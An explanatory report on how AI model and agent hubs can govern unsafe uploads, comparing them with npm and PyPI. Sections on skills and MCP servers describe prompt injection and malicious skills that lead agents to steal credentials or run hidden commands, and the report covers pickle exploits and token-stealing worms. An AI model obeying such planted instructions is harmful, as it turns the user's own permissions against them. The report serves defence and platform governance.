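# Governing unsafe uploads on AI model and agent hubs: what package registries have learned

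## What registries and hubs distribute, and how an upload can do harm

A package registry is a public service from which developers' tools download reusable code. The two best known are npm, for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index, or PyPI. A programmer who has written a library for reading spreadsheets, for example, uploads it under a name, and anyone can then install it with a one-line command. Libraries depend on other libraries, so that command often installs code written by dozens of strangers. Almost anyone can open an account and publish, and usually nobody reads an upload before it goes live. This openness is responsible for much of the registries' usefulness, but it has also made them a convenient way to get malicious code onto other people's machines.

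Model hubs and agent hubs are newer than package registries but work in much the same way. A model hub hosts user-uploaded AI models, datasets and demo applications. The largest is Hugging Face. An agent hub distributes add-ons for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser. Most of these add-ons are skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Others are MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. ClawHub, the hub for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from nothing to tens of thousands of skills in the first half of 2026.

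Operators of AI model and agent hubs have to decide what to forbid, who may publish, how to check uploads and when to remove them. Package registry operators have made such decisions for years. How much of their experience applies to hubs depends on what runs when a machine downloads a stranger's upload.

All of these services receive more uploads than their staff can read. PyPI holds roughly 9.9 million releases. In its review of 2025, PyPI (2025) reported more than 130,000 new projects, or about 356 a day, and by the following April PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave a rate of 700 to 800 a day. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, so growth had slowed by summer. SkillsMP, a directory of skill files in public repositories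 on the code-hosting site GitHub, is much larger. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found 1,640,440 skills there in June, though many of the people who wrote them probably never meant to distribute them.

How much a small review team can cover depends on how concentrated downloads are. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's own figures. That is still about 44,000 repositories, but reviewing them closely would cover nearly everything people use. Downloads on ClawHub are less concentrated. The top tenth of its skills took 46.93% of downloads in the June count by Xiong and Zhang, so reviewing only those 6,500 skills would miss more than half of what users install. ClawHub also can't rely on its users to review skills, since 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

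### From upload to running machine

Packages take the shortest route from uploader to user. A maintainer, anyone allowed to publish new versions of a project, uploads an archive of code to the registry, which lists it under the project's name with a new version number. Later, a developer or an unattended build server runs an installer with that name. The installer fetches the exact version if the developer has pinned one, and otherwise the newest compatible version. It then does the same for every library the package depends on.

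Many packages carry an install script, which runs automatically during installation, before anyone has used the library. For most of npm's history, its installer ran these scripts by default, and a Python package that arrives as source code runs its own build steps in a similar way. Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's processor. But they run with the rights of the account that started the installation, which usually give access to its files, its stored passwords and any publishing tokens on the machine. (A publishing token is a secret string that lets a program publish on a maintainer's behalf.) Switching off install scripts helps, but it may only delay the harm, because the rest of the package runs with the same rights as soon as a program imports it.

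In early 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library for calling language models. They used a publishing token that had leaked through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy. The code ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. PyPI blocked the versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. From the library's normal traffic of about 1,700 installs a minute, PyPI's staff worked out that 40 to 50% of installs took whatever version was latest. In most of those cases, the user's tools probably selected the new release automatically.

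Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, a folder with a full history of its changes. The repository typically holds the weights (the numbers that training produced), some configuration files and a written description. The user's program gives the repository's name to a library such as Hugging Face's own Transformers, which downloads the files and loads them into memory. In the classic case, the danger comes from loading the files, since downloading them doesn't run any code they contain.

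For years PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models, saved weights by default as pickle, a Python format that stores a series of steps for rebuilding an object. The loader carries out these steps in order. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page explains that this is risky because one kind of step imports a function by name and another calls it with arguments from the file. Although the file cannot define its own functions, it can call built-in Python functions that execute any text as code. Unless the loader restricts which functions it will call, opening the file can do whatever the user's account can do. On a machine that loads models, that account may well have access to cloud credentials and private data. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page notes that code in a weights file "is not always malicious", which makes it harder to separate harmful files from harmless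 ones.

Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and labels, so it contains no code to execute. It also loads around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, which may have helped it spread. The Transformers library now loads safetensors files by default where a repository offers them, and Hugging Face advises users to set the library to refuse unsafe formats.

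A repository with safe weights can still contain dangerous code. Some models have a design that the Transformers library does not include, so their publishers add Python files that build it. If the user has switched on an option to trust remote code, the library runs those files with the same rights as an installed package. Hugging Face's demo applications, known as Spaces, mostly run on the company's servers, so the risk there falls on the host and any visitor who types in a password or an access key.

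A skill first reaches the machine's user as prose. OpenClaw's *How it works* page defines a skill as a versioned bundle of text around a central file, SKILL.md, with optional scripts and templates. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can publish one, as OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page explains, and one command installs it. An agent with command-line access can run that command itself. Most agents then keep a short description of every installed skill in their context, the text the language model works from, so that the model can pick the right skill for a task. The publisher's words therefore reach the model even if the user never uses the skill again. When a task seems to fit, the agent loads the full instructions and begins to follow them. This may involve running the scripts in the folder, fetching a web page or installing packages from npm and PyPI, so a skill can bring in every risk that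 packages carry.

The skill needs no new permission for any of this. If the user has already allowed the agent to run commands, edit files and use the network in that session, the agent can use those permissions to follow the skill's instructions. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same text can therefore do more on one machine than on another. A skill that is harmless in an agent that can only read documents may do serious harm in one with a command line and access to stored passwords.

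Most skills mention such powers. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action and found at least one in 85.06% of them. They found signs of shell commands in 58.08% and of network access in 57.06%. Their detector matched patterns of words, and a web address alone could count as network access, so the figures show what skills mention, not what agents did. Even so, a hub that banned skills from using shell commands would probably lose a large part of its catalogue.

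Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that an AI agent reads as data but that steers it to act against its user. An agent should clearly take no orders from a web page or an email, but that rule can't apply to a skill, because people install skills so that the agent will follow them. An MCP server is an ordinary program, often from npm or PyPI, and runs with the rights of the account that starts it, but the descriptions of its tools also enter the agent's context, where they can steer it.

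### Four kinds of unsafe upload

How an operator should respond to a harmful upload depends a good deal on how it came to be harmful. The simplest case is an upload that was malicious from the start. According to PyPI, most of the malware there consists of new packages that either have names easily mistaken for well-known ones (typosquatting) or are part of a plan to persuade someone to install them. Agent hubs attracted the same kind of upload within weeks, and OpenSourceMalware's *The software supply chain malware landscape* (2026) reports more than 700 malicious skills on ClawHub by the end of March. Such an upload starts with no users, so the hub has a little time to respond.

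In a hijacking, an attacker gains the publishing rights to a legitimate project and releases a malicious version under its name to its existing users, as happened to LiteLLM. In most weeks of early 2026, account takeovers made up less than 10% of the malicious packages that OpenSourceMalware recorded, before a spike in March and a surge through May. Package counts understate the problem, because one hijacked library can reach more machines in an afternoon than hundreds of obscure fakes ever will. Hijackings can also lead to more hijackings, since malware that steals publishing tokens from developers' machines lets attackers take over other projects.

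Other publishers endanger people without meaning to. A skill may send the agent to a web page for up-to-date instructions, so whoever controls that page can influence what the agent does long after a scanner has passed the skill. A skill may also request more secrets than its task requires. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examines 6,309 skill listings from 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and SkillsMP and profiles the openings that skills create for attackers, whatever their authors intended.

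ClawHub's scanners give a rough idea of how many uploads raise concern without being plainly malicious. In Xiong and Zhang's data, the scanner that uses a language model marked 22,862 skills as suspicious and one as malicious. The "suspicious" label covers both bad habits and possible bad intent, so the figure is not a count of careless skills. But a hub whose only verdicts were "malware" and "fine" would have had no sensible way to handle them. A warning and a request for a fix make more sense than a ban for an honest author who has made a mistake.

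Other uploads can be used to do harm because they work as advertised. In October 2026, Hugging Face's trending list included several models with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests or none. One of them, an image generator, showed 2.18 million downloads. Novelists and security researchers have good reasons to want such models, but people also use them to get material that no mainstream service will provide. Malware scanners don't help because the files contain no malware, so hubs must decide under their written rules whether a model may stay. Package registries face a milder form of this problem with security-testing tools, which attackers can use as well as defenders.

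Real cases do not always fit one kind. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added credential-stealing code; one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. These publishers presumably meant harm from the start, but the harmful code came in an update to people who already trusted the skill, much as in a hijacking. A check at first publication would have missed the code, and there was no stolen account to detect.

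### How far the comparison with registries goes

AI hubs handle publishing, names, accounts and updates much as package registries do. The two differ in what the files contain and in what happens to them afterwards.

| Point of comparison | Package registries | Model and agent hubs | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publishing | Almost anyone can open an account and upload | The same; ClawHub adds a minimum age for the publisher's GitHub account | Yes |
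| Names | Users find code by name, and impostors imitate names | The same for models and skills | Yes |
| Accounts | A thief with a maintainer's token can publish as the maintainer | The same; many skill directories rely on GitHub's accounts | Yes |
| Automatic downloads | Installers take the newest version unless the user pins one | Libraries fetch models by name; one command updates every skill | Yes |
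| Reading the contents | Reviewers can read code, with effort | Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights | Weakly, for models |
| Form of the payload | Code | Also ordinary prose, which works just as well in other words | Weakly, for skills |
| Rights | Those of the account that runs the code | Those the agent already has in that session | Weakly, for skills |
| Recalling copies | The registry can stop new installs but cannot reach old ones | Forks and converted models also live on under other owners | Weakly, for both |

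Of the similarities between package registries and model hubs, automatic downloading probably has the largest consequences. A program that loads a model by name normally downloads whatever the repository holds at that moment, unless the program's author has specified a fixed revision. The AI Wire reports that coding agents have also begun to download directly from Hugging Face, so more of these choices are now made without human oversight. If an attacker took control of a popular model or skill, the result would probably resemble the LiteLLM incident.

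The gap is widest for weights. One model on Hugging Face's trending list in October had 763 billion parameters, and no reviewer can read through them as they would source code. Testers can run the model and watch what it does, but they will very likely miss a fault that appears only on some rare input. Safetensors keeps code out of the file, but it doesn't prevent such faults because it doesn't affect how the model behaves.

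People can read a skill's text without knowing how to program, so in that respect it is easier to review than most code, but it is harder to screen automatically. Registries and antivirus tools recognise known malware partly by its fingerprint, a short value computed from the exact bytes of a file. Rewording one sentence of a malicious skill changes the fingerprint, but the agent may behave exactly as before. Attackers also disguise code, which takes more expertise than rewording a paragraph.

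Inherited rights are also not entirely new, since an install script has always been able to do anything the user's account can. The new element is the agent, which decides for itself which commands to run, under approvals the user may have given hours earlier for another purpose. The hub does not know which agent will load a skill or what that agent will be allowed to do, so it cannot tell from the file alone how much damage the skill could do.

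No registry can recall a bad version from machines that already have it. On AI hubs, users also routinely republish other people's work. Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, according to The AI Wire. Of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, Qwen itself had published 54. If the original weights were faulty, most of the repositories to correct would belong to people with no connection to the company. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a real attack that used malicious coding skills. The account behind them had already gone when the security firm AIR Security searched for their contents on 26 November, but the firm found them in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, the copies that GitHub users make of one another's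 projects.

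## Deciding which uploads to forbid

A moderator usually judges an upload from its name, its description, some files and perhaps a complaint, with many more uploads waiting. A written rule is useful if the moderator can apply it to that material in a few minutes and a colleague would usually reach the same decision. Rules against malicious code come fairly close to this standard, much closer than rules against harmful models.

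### Malicious code and the tools that resemble it

PEP 541, a Python community document that sets out which projects may stay on PyPI, defines malware by its purpose. The definition, which adamcysec reproduces in *PyPI's Terms of Use*, covers projects "designed to exploit or harm systems or users directly" and projects that steal data or help attackers control machines. A moderator can often apply it by comparing a project's code with its description. For example, a spreadsheet library has no reason to collect passwords and send them to an unknown server. Users would not have installed a library that did this if they had known, so almost nobody defends keeping it on the registry.

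Platforms disagree more about malware samples posted for research. GitHub allows malware and exploits to be posted for study because publishing them has educational value. It restricts access only in rare cases of widespread abuse, usually by requiring readers to log in. PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* borrows much of GitHub's wording but extends the ban to research material, since people use PyPI "primarily for installation and run-time use of code, and not for research". The difference makes sense because someone who opens a sample on GitHub normally reads it, whereas an installer may run what it fetches. Even a clearly labelled sample on PyPI could infect the computer of someone who mistyped a package name.

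Taken literally, PyPI's ban also covers dual-use tools, which are useful to both defenders and criminals. Yet PyPI has for years hosted pwntools, a library for writing exploits in hacking competitions. When staff don't enforce a rule as written, they can use their judgment, but honest publishers can't be sure what they may upload.

npm, which GitHub owns, has been more precise. The terms of npm forbid malicious code even when someone submits it for research, but accept tools "designed and documented explicitly to assist in security research". In July 2026, npm (2026) added a policy under which publishers of such tools must declare them in the package's metadata and include a text file that describes the risky functions and their legitimate use. Later versions must keep the declaration. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), declaring a tool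 does not guarantee publication, while failing to declare one may get it blocked by default.

Attackers can also fill in a form, and it is too early to know how many will. But the moderator now only has to check whether the publisher described a password cracker honestly, not decide whether it does more good than harm. The moderator can usually tell by reading the files.

ClawHub has similar rules for skills. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* page allows defensive security tools meant for authorised review that include clear points for human approval. It forbids disguised install commands and undeclared requests for passwords or private keys. Both thieves and careless authors can break these rules, but a careless author can often comply by editing the listing.

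Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them. The clause, archived in ConductAtlas' collection of company policies under *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, has no exception for research.

| Subject | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban on unsafe or hidden execution, account takeover and security bypass |
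| Research samples of malware | Ban | Ban | No exception in the malware clause | No separate rule |
| Dual-use security tools | Ban as written, looser in practice | Allowed with a declaration | Case-by-case judgment | Allowed for authorised, defensive use |
| Spam | Ban on bulk promotion and fake accounts | Ban on packages that display adverts or only reserve a name | Ban on adverts, bulk activity and rewards for likes | Ban on mass low-effort listings and inflated download counts |
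| Deceptive behaviour | Ban on impersonation and obfuscated code | Ban on false claims of affiliation | Ban on fraud and intentional deception | Ban on misleading claims about ownership, source or install requirements |

Spam is easier to recognise from a publisher's conduct than from any single upload. In June 2025, PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) described a campaign in which more than 250 new accounts published over 1,500 projects. PyPI removed the projects, disabled the accounts and stopped accepting addresses from the email domain involved. On an agent hub, volume alone is a poor sign of spam, because a language model can write a plausible skill in seconds and a prolific publisher may be honest. OpenClaw accepts large catalogues if the listings differ and have real users, but treats hundreds of unused or near-identical listings as abuse.

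### Maintainers who sabotage their own packages

Harmful code can come from a package's own maintainer as well as from outsiders. In January 2022, Marak Squires, who maintained the npm packages colors and faker, sabotaged both after complaining that large companies profited from his unpaid work. A new version of colors ran an endless loop that filled the screen with garbled text, and a new version of faker had no working code. Programs around the world that depended on the packages broke. npm restored an earlier version of faker, and GitHub temporarily suspended Squires's account.

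Two months later Brandon Nozaki Miller, the maintainer of node-ipc, protested against Russia's invasion of Ukraine by publishing versions that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. A later version only left a text file with an anti-war message. The maintainer of another package, es5-ext, made it print a message during installation on machines set to Russian time zones.

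Nobody had stolen these accounts, and a maintainer has every right to stop work on a project or take it in an unpopular direction. But the node-ipc update was malware by any of the definitions above, whatever one thinks of the cause, because it destroyed the files of people who accepted it expecting a networking library.

It is less clear whether npm's rules forbid the colors release, because an endless loop doesn't match any of npm's examples of malicious code: viruses, worms, rootkits, back doors and spyware. PyPI's wording covers this case better because it lists harms, including downtime, overuse of resources and data loss. npm also forbids packages that display adverts during installation, but the political appeal in es5-ext isn't obviously an advert.

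A hub operator should ban deliberate damage by anyone, including owners, whether or not the protest is justified. The owner of a popular skill could do the same harm by adding a sentence to its instructions, and the owner of a model could replace good weights with bad ones.

### Models that do what their users want

A hub could forbid any upload that its users would object to if they understood it. This test would rule out all the malware described so far, but it would wrongly allow an image model built to produce nude pictures of a particular actress. Users know what that model does and download it for that reason. It harms the actress, who never visits the hub.

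The kind of declaration npm requires doesn't help either, because an honest description of such a model only confirms the problem. A rule about descriptions may also lead publishers to write vaguer ones.

The wording of malware policies also doesn't transfer neatly from packages to models. Hugging Face forbids content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Moderators can inspect a package for malware it might transmit. But almost any capable coding model can generate malware, so the clause has to cover only models made for that purpose, or the hub would have to ban almost all capable coding models.

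Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale address this difficulty in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai. Like a document, a model may contain objectionable material, but it is also an open-ended tool. Gorwa and Veale distinguish between a model's intended use, the uses people have made of it and the uses it could have.

A moderator can judge an upload by its potential, actual or intended use, but each criterion has a weakness. Forbidding uploads for their potential use would rule out most good models, because a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a persuasive scam. Evidence of actual use is firmer, but it tends to come after someone has been harmed, and moderators never see much of it because people run downloaded models on their own machines. That leaves intended use, which a moderator must infer from the upload's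 name, description, sample outputs and training data.

Most hosts now use some version of an intent test. GitHub bans projects that are designed for or promote making sexual images of people without their consent, and looks at how a project is configured and marketed. OpenClaw's ClawHub refuses listings whose main purpose is abuse, and an earlier version of its rules gave more weight to "end-to-end abuse workflows" than to isolated keywords. This approach suits skills quite well because a skill that sets up accounts to get round a ban, for example, has to describe the steps in words, so a reviewer can see its purpose.

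### GPT-4chan and the responses short of removal

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, released a language model called GPT-4chan. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He then used bots running the model to post thousands of messages on the board, whose users did not know they were talking to a machine. He also uploaded the model's weights to Hugging Face.

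Many researchers objected. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face first switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser, which left it available to people with the skill to run it themselves. The company considered restricting downloads and finally disabled them.

There were some reasons to keep the model available. People who build hate-speech filters need examples of hate speech, and Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Other researchers could examine that odd result only if they had the weights. Probably the strongest argument against keeping the model was that Kilcher had already exposed unsuspecting people to its output.

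A year later, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* described four responses the company considers when users flag a model as high risk. The company can lower the model's visibility in trending lists and feeds, ask the owner to restrict access, ask the owner to make the model private, or disable access. It says it decides case by case, looking at the model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. It does not say which response belongs to which case, but the effects of each response suggest which cases it suits.

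Lower visibility suits lawful material that most visitors don't want to see, such as a model for writing violent fiction. Hugging Face also has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of the page. Both measures help prevent casual exposure, but neither hinders anyone who already knows the model's name, so they are too weak where a single determined user could do serious harm.

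Gating requires people to request access before they can download files. If gating suits any model, it suits one like GPT-4chan, which is useful to a recognisable group of researchers but of little use to the general public. Its effectiveness depends largely on who approves the requests. On Hugging Face, the model's owner normally does this and can make approval automatic, so gating protects nobody when the publisher is malicious. Approved users can also post copies elsewhere.

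Making a repository private gives its owner time to fix the problem. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee posting as no-mad told the owner of a demo application that its gallery broke the rules. The owner could still open and edit the application, and the employee offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the offending images or added safeguards. The same treatment would suit a skill whose developer wrote a careless request for credentials but meant no harm.

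Disabling access is the right response to malware and to models whose only purpose is to harm someone, where waiting for the owner to cooperate is pointless. ClawHub has a similar range of responses. Its moderators can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* page, and owners may still see why, so that they can correct the listing.

### Image models of real people

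Civitai and Hugging Face have both hosted small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw a particular person. Many of these people never consented. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag on Civitai at the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the subjects were not famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

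To compare the two hosts, the researchers also reviewed 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, leaving out those with few downloads. They judged each variant by its name and description, without generating images. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 variants (about 18%) depicted identifiable people, compared with 197 of 5,158 (about 4%) on Hugging Face. About 96% of the people depicted were women.

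The hosts' rules may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the policy's central value and explained that this covers how a model represents people's identities. Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, but the rule applied only to the pictures on display. A publisher could comply by illustrating a model with a modest portrait, even if the tags made the model's purpose plain. Almost 5,000 of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy".

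Civitai showed that it could enforce a clearer rule. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people.

Many of those models moved to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive site that preserved Civitai's listings and linked to the Hugging Face copies. Whether those copies broke Hugging Face's rules depends on which rule a moderator applies. Hawkins and colleagues cite a ban on content published without the consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all of them. 404 Media points to the ban on sexual content created without consent, and notes that these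 models produce sexual images only if a user chooses to.

Other cases were less debatable. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports dozens of models whose filenames openly advertised pornographic images of named celebrities. Catching these required someone to look at the uploads, not a better rule.

Enforcement has also been uneven in other ways. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but left up equivalent models of Joe Biden. A co-founder cited impersonation without consent as the reason for the removal. A hub that requires consent for one president but not another will have trouble convincing publishers that it is applying a rule.

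### How much to host

Hugging Face defends broad hosting by arguing that openness lets many people study AI systems and find their faults, and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. It concedes that openness also reduces control over risk. Security researchers similarly argue for publishing exploits because defenders learn from them. A practical argument against removing models is that they often reappear elsewhere with worse documentation and no moderators.

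For models of real people, these arguments seem too weak to matter. A researcher can study the problem without a public library of 34,000 named targets. Anyone with some photographs and a good home computer can train another such model, but only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity models behind those 14.9 million downloads, and a single account had uploaded 975 of the models. Most users evidently wanted a finished product, so refusing to host one and banning the most prolific uploaders would be a real obstacle for them.

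The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face show that removal moves some of the supply to other sites. They are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, though the two counts come from different lists and other copies surely exist elsewhere.

The "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face's trending list are better candidates for hosting. They have legitimate uses and no particular victim, and close substitutes are easy to find. Lower visibility and a plain description seem proportionate for most of them, but not for a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm from one misuse could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of useful research.

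### Content bans in law

The law has settled some of these questions, though more often for people who make and use harmful tools than for those who host them. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, member countries generally criminalise distributing programs made primarily for computer crime, if the distributor intends that use. A registry that unknowingly hosts malware lacks that intent. The treaty also exempts authorised testing.

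An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban came through an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

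The AI Act's prohibitions apply to those who place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The Act treats a model as a component of a system rather than a system in itself. A demo application that undresses people in photographs is plainly a system, and its publisher is the obvious offender. The prohibitions less clearly apply to someone who uploads only a file of weights, or to a host that merely stores it.

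Hosts can still be liable under the Digital Services Act, which the AI Act leaves in place. A host avoids liability for illegal content only while it is unaware of the content, and must act quickly once it knows. A credible report of a nudification app on a model hub therefore probably obliges the hub to remove the app, but the hub does not have to search for such apps itself.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act concerns images, it applies more clearly to the sample pictures on a model's page than to the model itself.

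Australia has gone furthest in regulating hosts directly. An industry standard in force since December 2024 gives "model distribution platforms" duties concerning child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas captured it in August 2026, now has a matching clause. It requires users, before uploading, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that anyone could use their content to generate either kind of material. This is a rule about potential use, the broadest of the three kinds of rule that Gorwa and Veale distinguish. A moderator can apply it by asking what precautions the publisher took, such as filtering the training data, without predicting everything the model might do.

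## Protecting the accounts and build systems that publish

In November 2026, researchers at Databricks, a data and AI company, published a study of about 5,400 malicious packages that appeared on npm from December 2025 through October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. By that measure, the average hijacked package had at least 1,300 times the exposure of the average package created by an attacker.

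The researchers began with packages their scanner had flagged. They kept a version only if a second source supported the finding, such as a public advisory or a removal by npm. This makes false positives unlikely, but the study leaves out any malware the scanner missed.

The download figures are weaker evidence. Each is a package's monthly downloads at the time of the scan, so for a hijacked package it mostly measures normal popularity, not how many people installed the malicious version. The malicious LiteLLM versions, for example, were available for about two and a half hours, roughly a 280th of a month. If every hijacked version in the study lasted that long and every attacker-created package lasted a full month, the gap per package would shrink from 1,300-fold to between four- and fivefold. The attacker-created packages are far more numerous, so they could then account for most of the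 real exposure.

That assumption is deliberately unfavorable to the study. It also counts every download of an obscure new package as a potential victim, though many of these downloads probably come from mirrors and security scanners. The 99% figure is not a share of victims, but a hijacking still deserves much more of an operator's attention than a typical fake.

Hijackings also come in bursts. The Databricks researchers found three waves, in May, June and August 2026, all involving the same family of self-spreading malware. Outside those waves, they found only a few hijackings a month. A hub could go for months without a serious case and then have more than a hundred at once.

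### From one stolen login to hundreds of packages

Many takeovers begin with a message to a maintainer. In July 2025, attackers hijacked the account of a former maintainer of the small npm library "is". They then posed as npm support and persuaded the main maintainer, Jordan Harband, to restore that account's publishing rights, as Endor Labs' *npm account takeovers are a growing malware trend* describes. Two months later, attackers phished a single maintainer and gained control of 18 packages with more than 2.6 billion combined weekly downloads, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

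Later that September, a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the spread from one victim to the next. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, has tracked the worm and its successors since then. An attack starts when someone gains the ability to publish one package, through a phished login, a stolen token or a compromised build system. The attacker releases a version that contains the worm. When a developer or a build server installs it, the worm searches the machine for npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cloud service keys. If it finds a token that can publish, it adds itself to the other packages the token covers and releases new versions, which spread the worm to those packages' users.

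After the initial compromise, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. One hijacked maintainer account published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour on 19 May 2026.

| Wave in 2026 | How attackers got in | How malicious versions reached npm | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Stolen or phished credential | SAP's approved build system | 4 packages |
| 11 May | Tampered build files at TanStack, with no stolen credential | TanStack's approved build system, then stolen credentials | 169 npm packages, and some on PyPI |
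| 19 May | One maintainer's npm account | Directly from the account | 323 packages |
| 1 June | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account | Red Hat's approved build system | At least 32 packages |
| August | The GitHub account of a library maintainer | Build systems, for the most downloaded victims | At least 868 packages |

The first four rows follow Unit 42's account. The August wave, which researchers named ChainDrop, began with the maintainer of Keyv and Cacheable, two libraries for storing temporary data. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) gave an early count of more than 400 packages. The security firm Aikido found at least 868, in 1,381 versions, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The attackers pushed their code straight into the projects' main branches, the copies normally used to make releases.

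These waves don't all come from the same attackers. On 12 May, a group called TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, so operators should expect more waves whatever happens to the original attackers.

AI projects were among the victims. The May wave infected the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral. The late April version collected configuration files for Claude and MCP servers, and it copied every environment variable on the machine. Build jobs often keep their Hugging Face tokens in environment variables, so a worm written for npm can also steal the tokens needed to change models.

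In most of the hijackings that Databricks studied, the attackers used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged. A hub that watches only for changes of owner would therefore miss them. An unusual burst of releases is a better warning sign, but some legitimate projects also release dozens of packages together. A hub could hold these releases until the maintainer confirms them.

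### Stronger logins and shorter-lived tokens

Two-factor login requires proof of identity besides the password, often a six-digit code from a phone app. npm made it compulsory in stages, starting with the packages that attackers would most like to hijack. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022) gave 31 May 2022 as the date the requirement would begin for maintainers of the top 500 packages. Maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependent packages were to follow later that year. PyPI has required two-factor login for all users since the start of 2024.

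A code from an app stops a thief who has only the password, but a good phishing page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site before it expires. Passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a phone, computer or small hardware device, prevent this because the browser will use each one only on the site the user created it for. In October 2025, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm would permanently stop accepting new registrations of code apps and later phase out existing ones.

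Passkeys need a person present, so an automated build server can't use them. Projects that release automatically have usually given the server a publishing token instead. npm's older "classic" tokens gave broad access to an account and had no expiry date. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced the revocation of all classic tokens on 9 December 2025. Developers who log in to npm from the command line now get a two-hour session.

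The replacement tokens last at most 90 days if they can publish. They also require a second factor by default, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), but a maintainer can turn that requirement off for automated work. This exception was too broad, because someone who found a leaked token without the requirement could use it to create new tokens or add another maintainer, and so keep control after the first token expired. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced the end of those powers in July 2026. npm also plans to block direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027, but they will still be able to submit a version for a maintainer to approve.

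A 90-day limit helps mainly with old tokens forgotten in build logs or on retired laptops. It hardly affects a worm, which uses a token within minutes of finding it.

The effect of the token reforms is hard to see in the Databricks data. The share of malicious packages that looked for npm tokens peaked at 22% in March 2026 and fell below 5% from May. The peak came three months after the December revocation, which makes it hard to credit the revocation for the fall. The researchers think attackers in this period were plausibly after the newer, more limited tokens and the secrets in automated build systems. The fall may mean that npm tokens had become less useful, or just that attackers had found the build systems more rewarding.

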